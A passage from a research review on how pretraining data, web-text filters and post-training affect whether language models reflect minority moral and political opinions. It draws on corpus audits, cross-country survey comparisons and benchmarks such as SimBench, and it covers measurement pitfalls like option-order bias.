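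The same audit shows how post-training could narrow opinion further. Stances were significantly stronger in the SFT data than in the pretraining data on five of the eight issues, and in the DPO data on three. For OLMo 2, the previous version of the model, 21 percent of the pretraining documents that took a position on liberal society opposed it, compared with 3 percent of those in the SFT data and 7 percent of those in the DPO data. A model that reproduced the SFT mix exactly would express opposition about a seventh as often as one that reproduced the pretraining mix.

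The ratio of 4.46 in the DPO data is weak evidence about the effect of DPO, because Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in a preference pair usually take similar positions. A pair in which both answers lean left adds two left-leaning texts to the count but does little to move the model left.

The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. Each is calculated from eight data points, and the 95 percent interval for the correlation between Dolma 3 and OLMo 3's base model runs from 0.62 to 0.99. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the interval includes zero. The stances in the four pretraining corpora also correlate with one another at 0.93 to 0.997, so OLMo 3's base model would probably match Falcon 2's corpus almost as well as its own. The corpora and the models could both reflect what people generally write in English.

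Correlation is also unaffected by scale. Suppose 70 percent of documents support a policy and 30 percent oppose it, which gives a stance of 0.4. A model that doubled this to 0.8 would support the policy 90 percent of the time, cutting the minority's share from 30 percent to 10. If it doubled its stance on every issue, its correlation with the data would still be 1. The correlation of 0.96 after SFT therefore doesn't rule out severe narrowing.

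The audit covers all training stages for only one model family. Its left–right scale can also miss minority moral views. For example, condemnation of eating meat might be scarce in both left-leaning and right-leaning documents, and balancing the two would not make it more common.

### What filters remove

Skew can also enter when developers select text. Most large corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers then discard pages that look like spam, pornography or poor writing, or that appear to be in another language.

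*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a corpus made from a single Common Crawl snapshot. One of C4's filters deleted every page that contained a word on a list of "bad" words. It removed 42 percent of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled African American English and 32 percent of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those labelled White-aligned English.

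African American English made up 0.07 percent of C4's documents after filtering. Based on the deletion rates, its share before the word filter was only about 0.11 percent. The word filter made the dialect scarcer, but most of the scarcity came from who publishes on the web, other filters, or errors by a classifier trained on tweets.

The word filter also removed some writing on a contested moral subject. Among the identity terms Dodge and colleagues checked, mentions of sexual orientation were the most likely to get a page deleted. They read a sample of deleted pages and found that 22 percent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 percent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex relationships, including marriage.

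Other filters have smaller effects, or effects in the opposite direction. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to newer Common Crawl samples and counted how many mentions of known people each removed. C4's word list, applied to sentences instead of whole pages, removed 4.2 percent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of mentions of Western men. A second word list and three toxicity classifiers removed less than 1 percent for every group. Quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a chosen set of good writing, removed 11 to 45 percent, and removed mentions of men more often than mentions of women.

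Which text a quality filter keeps depends on the writing chosen as its standard. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, which scores pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit. They ran it on 910,000 articles from US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas scored higher.

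Subject and style also affected the score. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points. A first-person account of why someone gave up meat could therefore score lower for both its subject and its style, whatever its moral position.

In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues tested ten filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. One filter, meant to keep only English text, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some removed pages mixed languages, and others were in English but full of foreign names.

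But the filters did not consistently disadvantage minorities. A widely used set of rules on length, repetition and symbols removed pages by self-described atheists less often than those of most other groups. Pages by Christians, Catholics and missionaries scored especially well on another English filter. Lucy and colleagues also found no significant relationship between a country's wealth and its filter scores.

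Quality filters are unlikely to explain the political imbalance that Ceron and colleagues found. According to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), RefinedWeb's developers chose not to use a quality filter. Yet RefinedWeb has a left-to-right ratio of 2.27, which is higher than that of the heavily filtered Dolmino 3.

These studies counted authors, dialects, places and people mentioned rather than moral positions, so they show how a corpus could lose minority moral views but not how many it lost. Geography may matter more than any single filter. Dodge and colleagues estimated that for every 10,000 C4 pages hosted in the United States, 340 were hosted in India and 3 in Nigeria. Many Indian and Nigerian sites use servers abroad, so the true gap is smaller. Still, people in both countries condemn contraception far more often than Americans do, and a corpus with so little text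 from them probably under-represents that view.

### Moral norms across countries

If training text covers some countries thinly, base models should predict moral opinion there less accurately. Ramezani and Xu (2023) ran an early test of this in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, using GPT-2, GPT-3 and a third English model. They compared the probabilities each model gave to opposite endings of a sentence, such as "In [country] getting a divorce is always justifiable" and "never justifiable". They correlated the scores with each country's average answers in two surveys, the World Values Survey (55 countries and 19 topics) and a Pew survey (40 countries and 8 topics).

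GPT-3's scores correlated at 0.85 with a set of moral ratings by English speakers, but at only 0.41 with the World Values Survey. The models matched rich Western countries better than the rest. For the other countries, GPT-3's scores overstated how acceptable people there consider abortion, political violence and wife-beating. For rich Western countries, they understated the acceptance of homosexuality and divorce that the surveys report.

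This pattern fits the corpus explanation, but Ramezani and Xu point out two possible causes. The training text might contain little about a country's norms, or it might describe them mostly from an outsider's perspective. An American's article about attitudes to divorce in Pakistan adds text on the subject without adding a Pakistani opinion.

Later models do better on average, but unevenly. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, tested 20 models on the same two surveys. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of 0.50 with the World Values Survey and 0.62 with Pew. The tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B scored close to zero on both, and Llama 2 70B scored −0.33 and −0.60, so size and tuning alone don't guarantee a good match. The comparison cannot separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training,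 because the models differ in size, data and tuning, and because the researchers asked GPT-4o for a numerical rating but calculated most other models' scores from sentence probabilities.

Ramezani and Xu reported correlations of 0.21 and 0.47 for the largest GPT-2 model they tested. Mohammadi and colleagues adapted their method and got 0.01 and −0.26 for a model of the same name and nearly the same size. Differences this large between two versions of one test suggest that small choices of wording and scoring affect the results, which is an especially serious problem for base models because their answers are noisy.

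Both studies also reduced each country's opinions to an average. A model could predict the average Indian view of divorce perfectly and still never express the view of the Indians who disagree. High correlations across countries therefore show that a model captures national differences, but are little evidence of how well it captures minority views within a country.

### Moral concepts inside base and tuned models

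Other researchers use moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns, such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, Aksoy (2024) gave a questionnaire based on the theory to four multilingual models in eight languages and found that their moral profiles varied with the language. But questionnaires alone cannot show whether a model lacks a concern that is missing from its answers.

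Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, gave seven base models and their tuned versions about 200 short scenarios for each moral foundation, such as sanctity. They recorded each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. To find a direction that represents sanctity, for example, they subtracted the average activations for other scenarios from the average for sanctity scenarios. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as about sanctity lay further along that direction than posts without that label.

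All five moral foundations were separable in all seven base models, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the layer where the separation was largest. At the low end of that range, the two groups of posts overlap heavily. The result is still evidence that models learn from pretraining text to distinguish these moral concerns, including loyalty, authority and sanctity, which research on people links to conservatism.

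Post-training strengthened the separation for care in Llama 3.1 8B by 0.35 and for sanctity in Mistral 7B by 0.25, but weakened it for all five moral foundations in Qwen2.5 7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. It left the separation in Llama 3.1 70B nearly unchanged.

Yu and colleagues also pushed activations along each direction while a model answered a moral questionnaire, and its answers shifted toward the corresponding foundation. Post-training made the Qwen models two to four times less responsive to this intervention and made the smaller Llama model and Mistral more responsive. These opposite effects suggest that post-training does not generally erase less common moral concerns, since that should have weakened them in every family.

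These results concern concepts rather than stances. A model needs the concept of sanctity both to write a sermon against contraception and to write an essay mocking such a sermon. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that base models never learned the concerns behind minority moral views, but it doesn't show how often they would express those views or whether that frequency matches the share of people who hold them.

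### Changing the text

Audits only find correlations, so a better test is to change the training text and see whether the model changes. Ramezani and Xu did this on a small scale. They continued training GPT-2, with the same next-word objective as in pretraining, on sentences made from survey answers. Each sentence reported what one person in a named country believes about one topic.

The model's correlation with the World Values Survey rose from 0.27 to 0.83 on country-topic combinations missing from the new text. It rose from 0.23 to 0.76 on countries left out entirely, and from 0.29 to 0.51 on topics left out entirely. New text can therefore correct how a base model represents moral opinion, and some of the correction carries over to questions the text did not cover.

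The correction lowered GPT-2's correlation with the English speakers' ratings from 0.80 to 0.71, and training on the smaller Pew survey lowered it to as little as 0.61. The small model was trained only on the new sentences and may have lost some of what it had learned before, so the drop might be smaller if developers mixed such text into a full corpus.

The sentences also included each country's minority opinions in proportion, because every respondent contributed their own answers. The experiment therefore came close to directly correcting skew in the training text. But Ramezani and Xu tested the retrained model only against national averages, so the results do not show whether it learned to give minority answers at the right rate.

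Ceron and colleagues cite several attempts to steer models toward chosen political opinions, including one by Feng and others in 2023, and say these attempts slightly changed the models' political leaning. They leave open how far changing the pretraining data itself would move a model's stances.

Dodge and colleagues found that a question-answering model whose base model was trained on C4 associated "Jewish" with positive descriptions more often than "Arab". In C4, the share of emotionally loaded words that were positive was 7.5 percentage points higher in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" than in paragraphs mentioning "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in C4's *New York Times* articles and absent in its Al Jazeera articles. Training on a different mix of outlets might therefore produce different associations, but the researchers did not train a model to test this.

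### Small shares of very large corpora

One reply to the corpus explanation is that a model may still learn a view that makes up a small share of its training text, because even 1 percent of a modern corpus is a lot of text. The version of Dolma 3 used for OLMo 3 contains about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and 1 percent of that is 60 billion tokens, or 600,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. African American English makes up only 0.07 percent of C4, but that is still about 250,000 documents.

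The argument is persuasive for views on widely discussed subjects. Ceron and colleagues' classifier labeled 234 of 194,335 sampled RefinedWeb documents, or 0.12 percent, as supporting restrictions on migration. At that rate, a corpus the size of C4, which has 365 million documents, would contain about 440,000 such documents, surely enough for a model to learn the main arguments.

Even a large corpus may contain few statements of a view that is rare within a rare subject. Suppose one document in 10,000 discusses a moral question and 1 percent of those documents defend a particular answer. That answer is then defended in one document in a million, or about 365 documents in a corpus the size of C4. Some of these will be copies, and others may defend the view badly. The audits do not establish how many good statements of a moral view the training text must contain before a model can argue for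 that view.

A model may also fail to learn something accurately even when it appears in the training text. Ramezani and Xu found that GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from the website of the Pew survey they used, so the page was probably in its training data. Yet neither GPT-3's ratings nor its ranking of countries by those ratings matched the survey's results.

Even where the reply succeeds, it concerns only what a model can say when a prompt asks for a view, not how often the model offers that view unprompted. An ideal base model's default answers follow each view's share of the relevant text, so a corpus ten times larger with the same mix would leave them unchanged.

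## Survey answers of base and tuned models compared

An audit of training text can find skew, but it can't show how much of that skew reaches a model's answers or what post-training adds. Comparing a base model with its tuned version gives better evidence of both. Researchers ask both models a survey question for which they know the share of people who chose each answer, then compare each model's distribution of answers with the public's. Both models went through the same pretraining, so any difference between them comes from post-training or from how researchers question them.

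The prompt usually lists the answers as lettered options and ends where the model should choose one. Researchers record the probability the model gives to each letter and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1. This method captures rare answers that a few sampled replies could miss. However, the order of the options and how the answer is extracted can affect the result.

### Early results from OpenAI's models

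In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) applied this design to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls of Americans. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, four of them base models. Their score uses Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the options, so "a great deal" is closer to "a fair amount" than to "not at all". A model scores 1 if its answers match a group's exactly and 0 if they are as far away as possible.

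| Group of Americans | davinci (base) | text-davinci-001 (SFT) | text-davinci-002 (SFT) | text-davinci-003 (reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.716 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| Attend religious services more than weekly | 0.784 | 0.708 | 0.750 | 0.689 |
| Never attend religious services | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.768 | 0.700 |

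All three tuned models matched every group in the table less closely than davinci did. From davinci to text-davinci-003, the score fell by 0.11 for very conservative Americans and by 0.06 for very liberal ones. SFT on human-written example answers was enough to lower the scores, and they fell again between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The table doesn't show exactly how much of the loss came from each stage, because those two models descend from a different base model that the study did not test.

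AI21's tuned model hardly differed from its base model. For moderates, the tuned model scored 0.804 and the base model 0.810. Tuning may therefore have little effect in some cases, but AI21 disclosed few details, and its supposed base model may already have had some instruction tuning.

The clearest sign of narrowing was that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on a single answer. Its approval of Joe Biden, for example, exceeded 99 percent. To find out whose opinions these answers resembled, Santurkar and colleagues adjusted each political group's real survey responses so that nearly all the weight fell on the group's most popular answer. On contentious topics, the model's answers were close to the adjusted responses of liberals and moderates. The model thus looked strongly Democratic but gave almost no weight to the view of Democrats who disapproved of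 Biden.

Naming a group in the prompt did not close the gap between base and tuned models. On 500 contentious questions, the base model davinci scored 0.825 when steered toward Hindus and 0.863 toward Protestants, while the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.743 and 0.739. But a high score doesn't always require much knowledge of opinion. Without steering, OpenAI's smallest base model, ada, matched every ideological group better than davinci did, although it had 350 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to davinci's 175 billion. Ada was also the only model that steering generally did not improve.

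### More pairs of models

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues extended the comparison to more model families in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). They used 741 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international surveys. One asks whether divorce is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. Each prompt began with a few sample questions and randomly chosen answers, so that base models would reply with a letter. They averaged the results over five such prompts. The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance between each model's answers and Americans' answers, where 0 is a perfect match. It also gives the average entropy of each model's answers as a multiple of the average for Americans.

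| Base model | Tuned version | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Distance, base with answers shuffled | Entropy, base | Entropy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Alpaca (SFT) | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 1.39 | 1.16 |
| LLaMA | Tulu (SFT) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.39 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 Chat (RLHF) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 1.21 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 Chat (RLHF) | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 0.52 |
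| Gemma 7B | Gemma 7B IT (SFT and RLHF) | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.41 | 0.82 |
| davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 Turbo (undisclosed) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 0.77 |

Every tuned model was further than its base model from American, Japanese and German opinion. The same was true on a 120-item personality questionnaire, except that GPT-3.5 Turbo was closer to people's answers than davinci-002 was. Sorensen and colleagues advise caution about that pair because they could not confirm that davinci-002 was GPT-3.5 Turbo's base model.

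Alpaca and Tulu are both built on LLaMA, and neither went through preference tuning. Alpaca's answers were only 0.03 further from Americans' answers than LLaMA's were, while Tulu's were 0.14 further. Narrowing can therefore happen during SFT, and its size depends on the training examples. This counts against the strong suppression explanation, in which preference tuning alone is responsible.

The base models don't fit the strong suppression explanation either. If it were right, they would give each view roughly the share it has among people. American and Japanese opinion are 0.26 apart, and every base model was further than that from American opinion. But the base models' answers were also more spread out than people's, and an overly flat distribution tends to give unpopular answers too much probability, whereas the corpus explanation predicts too little.

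The shuffled column suggests how much of the base models' advantage came only from spreading probability across the options. Sorensen and colleagues randomly reassigned each model's probabilities among them, which preserves entropy but removes any link between an answer's probability and its popularity. In four of the six pairs, the shuffled base model was still closer to Americans' answers than the unshuffled tuned model. But shuffling made every base model less accurate, so their original probabilities did carry some information about opinion.

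### SimBench and the effect of disagreement

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test, with 45 models and 20 datasets. The datasets include personality tests, gambling choices, moral dilemmas, and opinion surveys from Europe, Africa and Latin America. Their participants came from more than 130 countries. One part of the benchmark has 7,167 questions about each dataset's participants as a whole, and the other has 6,343 about particular groups, such as people in one age range.

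The score compares a model's error with that of a guesser who gives every option the same probability:

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

Here TV is total variation distance, P is the human distribution, Q is the model's distribution and U is the uniform guess. A perfect prediction scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0 and anything worse scores below 0. In practice the benchmark divides by the average uniform error over a whole dataset, because the formula would divide by zero on questions where people split evenly.

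In the benchmark, Hu and colleagues questioned base and tuned models differently. For base models, they used the probabilities of the answer letters. They asked tuned models to state what percentage of a described group would choose each option, because tuned models' letter probabilities gave much worse results, often below uniform guessing.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo-2 32B, scored 15.9. The tuned version scored higher in seven of the 13 pairs of base and tuned models, including every pair above 10 billion parameters except OLMo-2 13B. Tuning raised Qwen2.5's score by 14 points at 72 billion parameters but lowered it by 21 at 3 billion. Large tuned models were therefore better overall than their base versions at predicting people's answers, even though earlier tuned models had given narrower answers of their own.

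The average combines gains on questions where people mostly agreed with losses on questions where they were more evenly split. Hu and colleagues grouped questions by normalized entropy, the entropy of people's answers divided by the highest value possible for that number of options. It runs from 0 when everyone agrees to 1 when the options are equally popular. On questions with the most agreement, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The gain shrank almost linearly as disagreement rose (r = −0.942) and became a loss at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, which is a 76/24 split when there are two options.

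This correlation describes averages over groups of questions, and individual questions vary much more. In a regression on single questions, the dataset, the model and the level of human disagreement together explained only 17 percent of the variation in error. Part of the pattern would appear even if base models just spread their answers evenly across the options, since an even spread is most accurate where people are most divided.

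Hu and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to try to separate the benefits of tuning from its harms. This method splits an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, here the normalized entropy of the model's predictions, and a part that doesn't. Tuning lowered the normalized entropy by 0.11, and each additional unit was associated with 15.6 more points on the benchmark. Multiplying the unrounded figures gives a loss of 1.74 points through reduced entropy. The direct effect was a gain of 6.46 points, for a net gain of 4.72. The analysis controlled for the level of human disagreement, the model family and the dataset.

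The researchers attribute the direct gain mainly to better instruction following. But base models were measured by letter probabilities and tuned models by stated percentages, so the gain also includes any effect of that change in method. The loss of 1.74 is also specific to this setting. It measures how much accuracy tuned models lose by predicting too little disagreement among people, and their own answers could vary far less than their predictions.

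Scores for OLMo-2, whose developers released a model from each training stage, give a rough idea of where the changes occur:

| OLMo-2 size | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

The score fell after SFT at all three model sizes, and DPO then raised it in the two larger models. One would expect the opposite if preference tuning caused most of the decline, although the questioning method also changed at the SFT stage.

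Training on many people's differing choices apparently preserves more spread in a model's answers than training toward one good answer. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the ordinary tuned version. Like base models, Centaur improved as human disagreement rose, while the ordinary tuned version did best where people agreed.

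### Religious groups and discouraged traits

In the second part of SimBench, which is more directly relevant to minorities, Hu and colleagues asked five of the strongest tuned models to predict how a particular group would answer a question. They compared each prediction's score with the score for predicting the general population's answers to the same question.

| Characteristic named in the prompt | Change in score |
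|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.91 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −4.97 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.83 |
| Income or social standing | −4.51 |
| Education | −2.55 |
| Age | −1.50 |
| Gender | −1.24 |

After post-training, predictions became less accurate for every kind of group, and the drop was largest when the prompt described how actively people practiced their religion. Moral opinion often varies with religious practice, so post-training may also make models worse at predicting views such as opposition to contraception. The measured drop is probably an upper limit, because the researchers chose questions on which groups differed most. The benchmark also names only one characteristic at a time, so it doesn't test predictions for narrower groups such as devout young women.

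*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, Vedanta and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from five families of models with Pew survey results from 12 Asian countries and territories. The models generally matched public opinion on broad social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities. Asking in a local language or describing the respondent reduced the errors without removing them.

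Neither result shows when the weakness arose. SimBench reports group-level figures only for tuned models, which might have lost these views in post-training or never learned them well.

SimBench's results on discouraged traits and beliefs have the same limitation. Even the best models often did worse than uniform guessing on a test of Machiavellianism, the belief that manipulation is an acceptable way to get results. One item is the advice never to tell anyone your real reason for doing something unless it is useful. The models also did very badly at predicting conspiracy beliefs and how funny people find jokes.

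Hu and colleagues suggest that alignment may inhibit models from simulating views that violate common norms. This is plausible for Machiavellianism, since developers train assistants to be honest. It is less convincing for jokes. Alignment might also be expected to suppress right-wing authoritarianism, but GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 on a scale of it. Volunteers on a personality-test website took the Machiavellianism test, so a model could also go wrong by predicting the general public's answers instead of theirs. Testing the base models on the same items would help separate these explanations.

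### Predicting an answer and giving one

A tuned model may correctly estimate that 20 percent of people hold a view, yet never express that view when answering survey questions. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, using GPT-4o and 100 of the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had collected. When they asked the model to answer as a described person, it gave the same answer all 50 times for 57 percent of person-question pairs. The pooled answers of 100 simulated people had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real results, compared with 0.22 when they asked the model once for the percentages.

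They also compared base and tuned models on artificial tasks, such as choosing between two options with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent. Tuning raised the average error from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. Public descriptions of Mistral's training mention SFT but not RLHF. In OLMo-2 the error rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning.

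Two checks link the error to post-training. A version of Qwen2.5 trained further on code, but not on instructions, did slightly better than the base model. The error also grew as Jang and colleagues applied more of tuning's changes to a model's weights. However, these tasks have no moral content, and the base models were not reliable at them either.

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of comparison on real opinions, using three pairs of open models and 59 Pew questions about the economy. In one test, each model played an interview participant and answered each question 100 times in its own words, and another model matched the answers to the survey's options. In the other, each model directly estimated the percentage of people who chose each option. The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' results and people's answers,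 for the general public and six groups. Guessing uniformly across the options gives a distance of 0.271.

| Model | Answering as a participant, base | Answering as a participant, tuned | Estimating percentages, base | Estimating percentages, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

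Tuned models were much worse at answering but, in two of the three pairs, better at estimating. This explains how Santurkar and colleagues could find that tuning made models less representative while SimBench found that large tuned models predict opinion better. It also supports a version of the suppression explanation in which tuned models retain knowledge of public opinion but no longer answer in proportion to it.

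Tuning again increased error unevenly. It raised Qwen3's error from 0.284 to 0.597 when the prompt described a very conservative person, and from 0.273 to 0.400 when it described a very liberal person. The two Olmo pairs showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Tuned models also exaggerated the differences between groups to about twice their real size, while base models shrank them to about 70 percent of it. A tuned model asked to speak for a group may therefore give the group's stereotypical opinion and leave out the views of its dissenters.

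Despite their advantage in answering, the base models beat uniform guessing in only 11 of 21 comparisons when accuracy was measured by total variation. They did better on Wasserstein distance, which gives credit for choosing a neighbouring option.

Even the interview test does not strictly measure default answers, because the instructions told tuned models to reflect the full range of American opinion or to speak as a member of a group. The earlier studies that gave no perspective came closer, but they made models choose among lettered options, whereas a chat assistant can decline to take a side or describe several views. Santurkar and colleagues found that tuned models chose the option to refuse only a few percent of the time, so survey answers may poorly predict what an assistant tells its users.

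### Small minorities within the averages

Tuning can also bring a model closer to public opinion on a question while removing the minority view from its answers. If 95 percent of people give one answer and 5 percent the other, disagreement is low (normalized entropy is 0.29), which puts the question in the range where SimBench found that tuning helps. Suppose a base model gives the minority answer 30 percent of the time and tuning reduces this to zero. By SimBench's formula for a single question, the score rises from 44 to 89.

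The same is true of questions with three options. If 5 percent of people choose one of them, normalized entropy can't exceed 0.78, however the rest divide. It is 0.77 in the example where 5, 40 and 55 percent of people give different answers about eating meat. SimBench's harmful range therefore consists mostly of questions on which two or more large groups disagree, and its average gain on other questions could occur even if a small minority's view were lost completely.

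A more direct test would take every answer that fewer than, say, 10 percent of people choose and compare the probabilities that each base model and its tuned version assign to it. The same surveys could supply the questions, though some include few moral ones. For example, only 4 of the 1,498 questions that Santurkar and colleagues used are classed under abortion. Outside researchers could run this test only on open models, because companies do not release the base versions of their most capable systems.

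## Whether a base model's spread of answers is opinion or noise

Base models usually give more spread-out survey answers than their tuned versions. This could mean that they preserve more minority views, or that their answers don't depend on the question. For example, a model that puts a third of its probability on each of three options about eating meat will choose the one condemning it a third of the time, even if it has learned nothing about that position. In that case, a narrower spread after tuning might show only that the model's answers had begun to depend on the question.

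### What remains after shuffling the options

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested this with 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They put the questions to 43 base and tuned models and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters with the answers of about 3.2 million Americans.

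Americans split almost evenly when asked their sex, while most answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. Yet each base model's answers had similar entropy on both questions and on most of the others. Entropy depended mainly on the model's size, because smaller models were more biased toward whichever answer was labeled A. Tuned models were about as biased toward A as base models were.

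To correct for this, the researchers repeated each question with the answers in different orders and averaged the results. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 80 percent whether A stands for yes or no. "Yes" then gets 80 percent in one order and 20 percent in the other, which averages to 50 percent. After this correction, base models of every size gave nearly uniform answers to every question, including the one about giving birth.

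The tuned models' corrected answers varied more from question to question, but tuning did not consistently bring them closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to a uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions. On a question where most people agree, moving away from an even split can be an improvement, so a fall in entropy on such a question is not evidence of lost minority opinion.

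Census questions are unusually hard because they ask for facts about a person whom the prompt never describes. Training text also contains far more arguments about abortion than completed census forms. However, newer base models also do badly on opinion questions. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* reports how Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B answered six sets of Pew questions before any tuning. Each model picked the first option on at least 94.9 percent of the questions in every set, and on all of them in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and question set. The researchers concluded that these answers could not be treated as value preferences and left them out of their analysis. But they recorded only the most probable option, so a model that gave it a probability of 40 percent would look the same as one that gave it 99 percent.

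Those options had numbers instead of letters, so the problem is not specific to the letter A. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models still preferred A when it was moved to other places in the list, which suggests that the label matters more than the position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews further evidence for this but notes that researchers still disagree about the direction of the bias. It recommends shuffling the options as the only workable remedy for models that return just text.

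Small tuned models have similar problems. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average survey answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found systematic order effects in every model it tested.

The order of the options matters much less when a question has a right answer that the model can work out. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), shuffling the options changed the result on 0.5 to 6.2 percent of law-school admission questions for leading models, compared with 25 to 30 percent for small ones. Labels and positions may therefore matter most when a model has no firm basis for choosing. If so, a good score on such a test doesn't guarantee stable answers to contested moral questions.

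### Why near-uniform answers can score well

A model that spreads its answers uniformly will be close to any evenly split population, regardless of what it has learned. The table compares a uniform model with an informed one that ranks the answers correctly for each population but exaggerates the majority's share. Distances are total variation, and lower means a closer match.

| Population's answers | Informed model's answers | Distance, informed | Distance, uniform |
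|---|---|---|---|
| 30 / 30 / 40% | 20 / 20 / 60% | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 5 / 40 / 55% | 1 / 30 / 69% | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 2 / 8 / 90% | 0 / 3 / 97% | 0.07 | 0.57 |

The uniform model wins on the first population and loses badly on the third, although it gives the same answers to both.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in real surveys, where models appeared to represent a group better the more evenly its answers were split. This held for US states in the census data and, especially after shuffling, for about 60 American groups in Pew polls and about 60 countries in international surveys. It offers another explanation for why the base models Santurkar and colleagues tested all best matched lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Within their categories, those groups have the most evenly split answers. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched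 poorly, have the least evenly split answers. A group's low score is therefore weak evidence that the training text neglected its views.

The same problem affects tuned models when they estimate public opinion. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked the tuned model OLMo 3.1 32B what percentage of people would choose each answer in the World Values Survey, without naming a country. The model's estimates matched Mongolia second best out of 66 countries and regions, although it had seen almost no Mongolian text. The next table gives the alignment scores, where 1 is a perfect match. Its last column divides the model's gain over uniform answers by the largest gain possible.

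| | Model's score | Score of uniform answers | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 46% |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 18% |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 7% |

By this measure, the model's answers fit the United States much better than they fit Mongolia. On SimBench, which makes a similar correction, the best base model scores only 15.9 out of 100.

Even a little noise can hide corpus skew against rare views. Suppose 5 percent of people hold a view and 2 percent of the relevant text expresses it. A base model distributes 90 percent of its probability in proportion to the text and spreads the other 10 percent evenly over three options. It gives the view 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 33.3, or about 5.1 percent, which nearly matches public opinion, as the strong suppression explanation predicts. If tuning then removes the noise and changes nothing else, the view falls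 to 2 percent. Someone comparing the two models would attribute the shortfall to post-training, though it came entirely from the corpus.

### First tokens, written answers and chat formats

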